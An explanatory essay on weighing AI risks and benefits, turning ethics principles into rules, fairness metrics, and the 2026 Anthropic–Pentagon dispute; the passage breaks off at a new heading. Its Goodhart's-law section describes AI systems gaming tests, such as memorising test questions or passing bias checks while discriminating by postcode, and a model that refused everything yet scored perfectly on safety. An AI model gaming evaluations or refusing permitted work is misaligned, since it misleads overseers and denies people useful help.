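These percentages look too high to me, even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs $85,000. The model seems to count the cost for only one year, although the spending goes on for ten.

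The case for spending is stronger if the danger is greater. At a 5% risk, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the same year of spending would be worth $125,000 a person. The case is also stronger if the first few billion dollars do much more good than the model assumes, which seems plausible for a field that is still small. Jones is right that people should be willing to pay a great deal to remove the risk, but how much they should spend depends on how far the spending would reduce that risk.

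Nobody has measured that, and it matters just as much for proposals to slow AI down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1% a month. The regulator also promises to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival country can't overtake. At full speed, the most dangerous period of development would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many experts would put the risk far lower.

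Without new safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The developer would have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months of work with all of the company's computing power, the work would take about 17 of the 30 months that the regulator's deadline allows for everything. But if safety research is only half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

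Gan proposes doing safety research first and building the more powerful models afterwards. Because computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, a company that started a year late could follow its original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's central estimate, the cheapest version of this plan begins with 7.5 months of safety research and costs customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years. A plan that allows for much less productive research costs 13% but still cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

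Spending an extra year on safety research before building much stronger AI models would be well worth it if the estimates of the benefits and risks were right. But this works only if lessons from today's models still apply to the stronger ones. If they don't, a company that did all its safety research first would have spent the extra year studying the wrong models.

### Precaution, and protection first

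When nobody knows the probabilities, some people prefer a rule of caution to invented numbers. The best-known such rule is the precautionary principle. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version would make developers prove that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. India's principle of "innovation over restraint" puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology.

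The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a regulator holds back breast-screening software until its makers have proved it harmless, some women's cancers will go undetected in the meantime. Following the principle, the regulator would have to forbid both the software and the delay.

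This objection doesn't apply to the Rio version, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also supports some precaution, even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result, because some mistakes are permanent and waiting brings information. By this reasoning, a government should be much more cautious about publishing the weights of a model that could help make a pandemic virus than about releasing a chatbot that gives bad restaurant advice.

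Governments can also prepare before they decide how to regulate AI. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describes a dilemma: early rules may be badly designed, but later ones may come too late to help. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. For example, a government that hires people who can test frontier models loses little if the models turn out to be safe.

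Another approach, differential technological development, changes the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens, which may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all of biology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of this could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

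Funders can reduce risk by speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Post-quantum cryptography, for example, was ready before AI found weaknesses in the older methods. This approach is harder to apply to a dual-use technology such as protein design, because a funder can't speed up the protective ability without also speeding up the dangerous one. But the funder can still pay for a vaccine factory, which is of little use to someone trying to make a poison.

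### Do safety rules slow innovation?

Rules can slow innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed that product liability law might be extended. But the drop partly reflects uncertainty about the law, so it is better evidence against unclear rules than against strict ones. Patent counts also can't show whether patients lost useful implants or were spared faulty ones.

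Rules may also help innovation. Requiring trials like the Swedish one would delay screening software but give hospitals a reason to trust the products that passed. Without that requirement, a company with good software might struggle to distinguish itself from one that is merely good at selling. This argument is plausible, but we can't use evidence from medical devices to estimate how large either effect would be for frontier AI.

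In *Responsible AI: The Good, the Bad, the AI*, a study of how organisations use AI, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) argue that creating value and acting responsibly are in a lasting tension, or "paradox". A careless company eventually loses money through fines, failures and a damaged reputation, but an overly cautious one loses business to its competitors. They think it is a mistake to look for the right amount of safety at all, because new technology and laws keep changing the best answer, so a company that calculates it once will always be out of date.

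They recommend ways of living with the tension instead. A bank might use AI freely to schedule meetings but very carefully to approve loans, or alternate between expanding its use of AI and reviewing it. It could also accept that the argument will never end, or look for a new design that serves both aims.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that weighing is a mistake. Jafari and colleagues define a paradox partly as a situation where no choice gives both the most value and the least risk, which is true of any ordinary trade-off. Their proof that calculating makes the tension worse assumes that organisations always react late, and a company can avoid some of the delay by recalculating as things change. They tested the framework by asking 12 experts to rate it, and the favourable ratings aren't evidence that companies using it cause less harm.

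Getting more benefit from AI doesn't always require giving up safety. The Swedish screening programme gave up very little for its benefits, but Anthropic probably gave up some safety when it chose the more usable version of Mythos 5. A company that has not yet made the easy improvements can increase both safety and benefit, but once it has made them, it has to choose between the two.

### Whose benefit, and whose risk?

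All of these calculations add up gains and losses across a whole society, which hides how differently its members would choose. In Jones's formula, with risk aversion of 2 and an annual extinction risk of 2%, a person should want to continue only if v is below 5. An average American has a v of 6 and should want to stop, while someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and should want to continue. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should want to stop even if the risk is only 1%.

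The poorer man's choice makes sense only if he gets richer. The formula gives everyone the same 10% growth a year. But if most of the growth goes to the owners of AI companies, the people with the most to gain from it may be the least likely to receive it, and the poorer man is taking the same risk of death as the owners for a much smaller reward.

The models also leave out consent. Bostrom's patient can read about the operation, ask for a second opinion and refuse. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused and children too young to be asked. A favourable expected value would not make that acceptable to all of them, just as good odds do not entitle a surgeon to operate on an unwilling patient. But if everyone had a veto, the sick could never have a cure that carried any risk to the healthy.

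## Why is it hard to turn the principle into rules?

After a government decides how much risk to accept from AI, it still has to tell companies what to do. "Use AI for good" is little help, because a banker can agree with it and still not know whether to buy a particular piece of software. Turning the principle into a rule requires settling six questions.

Suppose a town requires restaurants to keep raw chicken below 5°C. The table compares the town's answers to the six questions with those available under "use AI for good" when a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan.

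| Question | Keep raw chicken below 5°C | Use AI for good |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Anyone who runs a restaurant in the town | The bank, the company that sold the software, or the developer of the model inside it |
| Which acts are covered? | Storing raw chicken | Building, selling or using the software, or perhaps only refusing a loan |
| Where is the threshold? | 5°C | Better than the old loan officers, better than other software, or harmless to everyone |
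| What counts as evidence? | A thermometer reading | Repayment figures, complaints, a test for bias, or the bank's word |
| Who judges? | The food inspector | The bank, its customers, a regulator or a court |
| What follows a breach? | A fine, then closure | Nothing in particular |

Because of these gaps, honest people can disagree with no way to settle the matter. If the bank starts refusing most applicants from one neighbourhood, it can blame the software company, which can reply that the bank chose the cut-off score. The bank may add that it now approves more people than its loan officers did. That may be true, but it doesn't help a nurse who was refused a loan she would have repaid.

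The answers also depend on each other. If repayment figures are the evidence, an outside judge needs the power to demand them from the bank. If the penalty is closure, the threshold has to be clear enough for a careful bank to know it won't be closed.

### More than 160 sets of principles

Many organisations have published principles for AI without settling these questions. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review of ethics guidelines from around the world, found 84 of them. Companies and government agencies had each written more than a fifth. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and avoiding harm in 60.

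Promoting good appeared in 41 of the documents, but few defined it. They also differed on who should benefit. Companies tended to mention their customers, while other proposed beneficiaries included "everyone", humanity, the planet and "all sentient creatures". The choice matters because software that lets a farmer keep more hens in each shed might be good for customers and bad for the hens.

Jobin and colleagues found that thirteen of the documents did not name their intended audience. Others held developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible for what AI does. The researchers also found it unclear who should enforce the principles and what to do when they conflict. For example, some guidelines call for larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to combine with giving people more control over their own data.

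The number of documents has since grown faster than the detail in them. Jafari and colleagues cite a later count of more than 160 sets of principles. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine reviews of the research and found that few described mechanisms an organisation could use, or analysed how the principles conflict. This was a quick survey of two databases, so it may have missed better work. But people who have to apply principles have noticed the same gap. In a UN staff paper, *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, Hogenhout (2021) recommended that the organisation accompany its principles with technical standards, assessment methods, staff training and a compliance policy.

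### Why medicine is a poor model

Many AI guidelines resemble the very broad principles that doctors work with, such as doing good and avoiding harm. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives four reasons why principles that work in medicine may not work in AI.

One reason the principle is hard to turn into rules is that AI development lacks the common aim that medicine has. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. A company that develops software for loan decisions has no equivalent to the patient. The bank, the loan applicant and the company's shareholders want different things, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders.

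Medicine also has a long professional tradition. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it repeatedly. Some of the most important changes in medical ethics followed atrocities, such as the Nazi doctors' experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers, by contrast, come from many fields with different traditions, and they may never meet or even hear about the people their systems harm.

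Medicine has proven methods for putting its principles into practice. Ethics committees, professional boards and hospitals have turned "avoid harm" into policies that staff can follow without going back to the principle each time. Researchers have proposed many methods for building values into software, but as of 2019 they had tried them mostly in universities, where taking longer did not mean losing sales.

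The last difference is accountability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. A professional society for computing can expel a member, but the member can keep working because programmers rarely need a licence.

Mittelstadt acknowledges that none of this has prevented serious misconduct in medicine. His argument is also weaker where AI is part of medicine. Unlike the loan applicant, a patient screened with AI software still has a radiologist who has a duty to them and can lose her licence, whatever the software's developer thinks about ethics.

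### Does a code of ethics change what developers do?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the best-known code of ethics in computing, that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), changes ethical decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the rest.

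Everyone then read about 11 difficult situations and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, they could copy work data onto a personal drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, among either students or professionals.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software reduced a diesel car's pollution only when it detected that inspectors were testing the car. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

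*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) says the main finding shows that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero", which is too strong. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Both groups had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that message. McNamara and colleagues mention several studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, as well as some that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites an analysis of many studies that may explain the difference. It found that a code has no discernible effect just by existing, but does have one if an organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture.

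McNamara and colleagues did find that students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal made better decisions. None of these 19 students would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that the story changed their minds. But it is plausible that people learn more from a case they remember than from a list of principles.

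A later experiment measured the programs developers wrote instead of asking what they would do. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. One group received unrepresentative data, and another received better data. Two more groups received the unrepresentative data along with either a reminder that algorithms can be biased or both the reminder and a plain guide to correcting the problem.

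The reminder made the predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues concluded that most of the bias came from the data. For this task, buying good data would have helped a company more than giving its engineers the reminder.

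Procedures may also help people who are not enthusiastic about them. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) reports that developers who used RESOLVEDD, a structured method from business ethics, showed more responsibility even though they were not personally motivated to use it. That is encouraging for managers who need to act before everyone on their team cares about ethics, but developers who show more responsibility do not necessarily build less harmful systems.

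### Ethics washing

Unenforced codes do little, but a company may have other reasons to publish one. Mittelstadt points out that signing up to vague principles requires nothing of developers, can improve their reputation immediately, and gives politicians a reason not to pass new laws. Critics call this *ethics washing*, which means using ethical language to appear responsible while avoiding real constraints. Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021), in *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, take the term from Wagner, who also wrote of "ethics shopping". With more than 160 sets of principles available, a company can probably find one it already follows.

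Daly and colleagues mention that Google dissolved an ethics board about a week after setting it up, and later announced a service to advise others on ethics. This looks bad but doesn't prove that Google was insincere, since a company can fail at something it honestly tried to do. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and it is easier to check whether the company's principles have ever made it give up something profitable.

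Daly and colleagues cite Bietti's term "ethics bashing" for criticism that dismisses ethics altogether because companies have misused the word. Such criticism goes too far, because someone still has to argue about right and wrong before a legislature can write a good law.

Making principles legally binding does not solve the problem by itself. Daly and colleagues describe a 2019 US executive order that bound government agencies to AI principles, including the protection of civil liberties. The government then promoted deregulation, under which agencies were to remove barriers to AI. They use the term "law washing" for cases where the force of law gives an impression of control but does not prevent unethical uses.

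### "Be fair" can mean incompatible things

Developers who want to follow a principle may be unable to satisfy every reasonable reading of it. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

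Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Four numbers describe how such a program treats a group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

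Anyone who knows three of them can calculate the fourth:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The program has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups.

In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and the program flags 400 of them. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in all, including 100 of the 500 who will not reoffend, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. In group B, 200 people will reoffend, and the program flags 160 of them. It flags 200 people in all, including 40 of the 800 who will not reoffend, so the false-alarm rate is 5%.

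An innocent person in group A is therefore four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B, although the program is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders. The developer can make the false-alarm rates equal, but only by letting either the precision or the share of missed reoffenders differ between the groups. The table shows three options.

| Equal in both groups | Unequal | Group A | Group B |
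|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and miss rate (20%) | False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate (20%) and false-alarm rate (20%) | Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Precision (80%) and false-alarm rate (5%) | Miss rate | 80% | 20% |

An innocent defendant in group A has good reason to object to the first option. A judge might object to the second, because half of the people flagged in group B would not reoffend, compared with a fifth in group A. Under the third option, the program would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, and the future victims of those 400 would have the strongest complaint. "Be fair" does not settle which of these people should lose out.

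The base rates in the COMPAS data, from Broward County, Florida, were closer together, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. By Chouldechova's formula, if precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, that gap alone would make the false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The recorded rates may also be misleading, because police find more crime where they look for it. If so, a program could meet one of these definitions in the recorded data and still treat people unfairly.

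The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never makes a mistake, but it can be small. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that people who use these programs seldom need exact equality. They examined 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race, using real data on subjects such as exam results and loans. In 29 of them, they could select people so that all three measures were nearly equal. This was usually possible when the measures were allowed to differ by about five percentage points and the base rates differed by no more than ten.

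This is good news for many banks and schools, but it doesn't remove the choice. Bell and colleagues showed that fair selections exist, but not that a program could find them in advance, because they searched data in which the outcomes were already known. Also, the base rates in the example above are 30 points apart. Someone still has to decide whether a difference of five points is close enough, when it could mean 500 more false alarms among 10,000 innocent people.

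### When a measure becomes a target

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, think organisations should keep several conflicting measures of fairness instead of all having to meet a single one, partly because each measure reflects what some people mean by fairness. A bank still has to choose, because it must release one program with one set of error rates. But if it publishes all the figures, people can at least see who is worse off because of its choice.

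Dai and Xiao's other reason is that when developers optimise a program for one score, the program tends to exploit that score. This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers relied on them for control. Strathern gave the law its familiar form, that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target.

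Volkswagen's software shows how this happens. A laboratory test is a good measure of a car's pollution as long as cars behave the same way in the laboratory and on the road. A manufacturer whose sales depend on the test can build a cleaner engine or find a cheaper way to pass. Volkswagen used software to pass, so its cars' test results were a very poor measure of their emissions on the road. McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

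AI developers can do the same without meaning to cheat. If a model's training data includes the questions from a test, its score will partly show how well it remembers them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of programs that pass a test for equal treatment of different groups but still discriminate through some other characteristic. A lender's program might do this by using people's postcodes. Dai and Xiao describe an evaluation of nine language models on political questions in which refusing to answer scored 100% for safety but did badly on usefulness.

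*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a separate minimum for each measure, so that high accuracy can't make up for poor human control. The chatbot that refuses everything would then fail, if usefulness were one of the measures. But the more exactly a regulator specifies a test, the easier it is to game as well as to comply with. An inspector can make gaming harder by changing the tests without warning, though companies then know less about what they have to do to pass.

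### In defence of broad standards

A vague principle can cover conduct that a precise rule misses. Volkswagen's engineers could design software around a specific emissions test, but a general duty not to deceive inspectors would have covered that software even if lawmakers had never imagined it.

Many legal systems depend on broad standards of this kind. Drivers and doctors have to take "reasonable care", but no legislature has listed everything this involves, so courts fill in the details. Suppose a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient, and a court finds the hospital negligent because other hospitals count their swabs. Every hospital now has a strong reason to count. After a few hundred such cases, "reasonable care" has a detailed meaning that nobody could have written down at the start. Mittelstadt hopes people can build up similar precedents for AI by studying real systems case by case.

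Principles can also help people coordinate before rules exist. In medicine, they gave doctors, researchers and officials a common language for identifying problems. The agreement that Jobin and colleagues found on transparency might do the same for AI. If most of the industry has endorsed transparency, a hospital that asks a supplier how it tested its software is making a normal request, even if no law requires an answer.

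This is a good defence of broad standards, but they work only under certain conditions. A court can judge reasonable care by asking what other careful surgeons do. It couldn't judge "good" that way, at least until AI developers have settled practices of their own. Disputes also have to reach a judge who publishes the reasons for a decision. The former Google engineers' case over "Don't be evil" ended in a private settlement, so it left no public reasoning for others to follow. An applicant whom a bank's software wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake, and so never complain.

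The cases also have to stay relevant, and the harm in them has to be small enough to learn from. Surgeons will still be using swabs in ten years, but a court might take three years to rule on an AI model, and by then its developer may have replaced it several times. If the harm is a pandemic, nobody should wait for the first case. Broad standards are therefore more promising for lending software than for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. For those models, governments need specific rules in advance.

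### What it takes inside one company

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes 12 months of observing how AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, tried to put its AI principles into practice. The company used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published principles under which its AI should be fair, accountable, private and secure, explainable and transparent, and "human-centric and socially beneficial".

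The company let each division work out its own procedures, provided they followed the principles. For the company as a whole, it wrote a compliance document that broke each principle into more specific commitments, and an online playbook with guidance for staff. It also set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI and an internal service to advise on ethics, and it hired an independent party to audit its work.

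These steps answer some of the six questions. Employees know that the principles apply to them, and a board judges the most difficult cases. But the compliance document still leaves a lot undecided. Under "fair", it includes a commitment to try to use robust and inclusive datasets, which an auditor can partly check, and another to treat people "fairly and equitably", which mostly repeats the principle. Neither has a threshold, so a team whose program had unequal false-alarm rates could not tell from the document whether it had failed.

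Mökander and Floridi found that AstraZeneca's main difficulties were familiar to managers of large organisations. The company had to apply the same standards across divisions that were used to running themselves, and get busy people to change how they worked. It also had to decide what the audit should cover, which was hard because it had always relied on statistics and it isn't obvious which calculations count as AI. Measuring the results was difficult too. The study does not show that AstraZeneca's AI became any less harmful, but it does show how much work a company has to do before anyone can assess this.

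Software developers have recently begun writing much more concrete instructions for AI systems themselves. Many projects now contain files that tell a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, how to behave. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 of these files and found statements related to ethical principles in 39.4% of them. Accountability usually became a requirement to get a person's approval, and transparency became an instruction to report honestly on the work. Fairness became making software accessible to people with disabilities and adapting it to other languages.

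An agent can follow these instructions more easily than "be fair", but they cover much less. They mostly concern the developers who work with the agent and rarely mention society or the environment. Some may just be good engineering practice. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey them. These developers were more precise than AstraZeneca, which kept the breadth of its principles and much of their vagueness, but they did it by leaving out most of the people affected.

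AstraZeneca also started with advantages that many AI developers lack. It already had procedures for managing data, quality and safety, and it worked in an industry where strict regulation protects patients. A start-up with a dozen engineers may have no procedures to build on and no regulator that expects any. The largest AI companies can afford the staff, but outsiders can't check their work without access to internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of such a company as one that draws on "deep, secure access to non-public information" and compares its practices with relevant standards. Such an audit is possible only if the company grants that access and the standards already exist.

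Governments could supply several of the missing conditions. They could require access for auditors, pay for work on standards and, as Mittelstadt suggests, license the developers of high-risk systems. Governments would find it much harder to create a common aim like the one doctors share with patients, because banks, loan applicants and shareholders will still want different things.

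## Who decides which uses are good?

A general may think it good to let a drone choose its own targets because that could save her soldiers' lives, while the engineer who trained the drone's software may think it evil. Both can endorse "AI for good", so whether the drone may choose its own targets depends on which of them has the authority to decide. In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers went to court over a similar disagreement.

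### Two uses that Anthropic refused to allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI received agreements with the same maximum value at around the same time. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

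The company had a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, may one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough for them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance even if it works well. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. One record of where somebody parked reveals little, but AI could combine thousands of such records into a picture of that person's whole life, and do this for everyone.

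In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Amodei and Emil Michael, a senior department official, were politely exchanging draft terms by email.

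Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

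On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a bakery that supplies an army base from using Claude to plan its deliveries. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the government had never before publicly applied this designation to an American company, and promised to sue.

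OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Amodei told his employees in a message that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". After the message leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

Hegseth's formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. That morning Michael, who had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

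### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main dispute over the wording | Whether Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system | Whether openly restricting a product counts as "manipulating" it |
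| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | Claude stays out of the department's supply chain |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful in August. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this, because it has no access to a model once the department installs it, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining complaint was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the government in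 the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had not let it respond first. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court gave more weight to the department's fears. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to spare one company a financial loss by managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

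Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They reasoned that even if Anthropic can't access an installed model, it shapes each new version through training, and the department will need new versions. They did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Both quotations are from Bot Mutiny's blog post on the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

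Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulation" alongside sabotage, she thought the word meant deceptive acts and did not cover a supplier that states its limits openly. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's reading could apply widely, because every AI developer shapes how its models behave. But under Henderson's reading, the department could not use this law against a supplier whose openly stated limits might make its product fail in battle.

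On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court was still considering the request on 20 November, when Morse expected it to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

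Claude therefore remains outside the department's supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on its use by other agencies. The government's actions have not always matched its legal position. Lin cited news reports from April that the NSA, part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

The courts had to decide what two procurement laws meant and whether the government had violated the Constitution. Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are good uses of AI.

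### Should the buyer or the supplier decide?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, which is a good reason to let the government decide. Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. If every supplier added its own conditions, a ship's captain might have to learn the moral views of a dozen companies before using her equipment. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception, a call nobody would want to make during a missile attack.

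The department also worried about what Anthropic might object to next. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny, citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, but a commander could still reasonably wonder about the next operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, calls this "operational uncertainty" and thinks Lin gave it too little weight. Katsas had the same concern and warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

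The case for the government depends partly on who decides what is lawful. When the dispute began, no American statute specifically banned fully autonomous weapons. The main limit was a department directive that required appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the department can rewrite that directive. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never passed it. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves many decisions to officials. They answer to an elected president, which gives them more authority than Amodei has, but it would be an overstatement to say that the American people had approved these uses.

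A supplier has a good reason to refuse if it knows its product is unsafe for the job. An aircraft maker that says its plane can't fly through ice is not taking over the pilot's job. This reason supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, at least until its models become more reliable. For its limit on surveillance, the company has to rely instead on the ordinary freedom to decline work it thinks is wrong, because it knows no more than anybody else about how much privacy Americans should have.

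How much that freedom should count depends on whether the government has alternatives. If only one company could build a model that would stop an attack on the power grid, its refusal would amount to a veto, and the case for compelling it would be much stronger. But Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. If so, Anthropic's refusal would cause the department some delay and expense, but it would protect Americans from surveillance only if the other suppliers refused too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they don't negotiate their companies' contracts.

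An obvious compromise is for Anthropic to decline the work and the department to buy from another supplier. Amodei offered to help with the transition, and Lin's ruling permits it. The harder question is whether the government may also use a security law against a company that refuses. In a letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, leaders from defence and technology called this a "category error", because Congress created the label to keep out foreign adversaries. An official who sincerely thinks Anthropic's limits could get soldiers killed would reply that the danger is the same wherever the company comes from.

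### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

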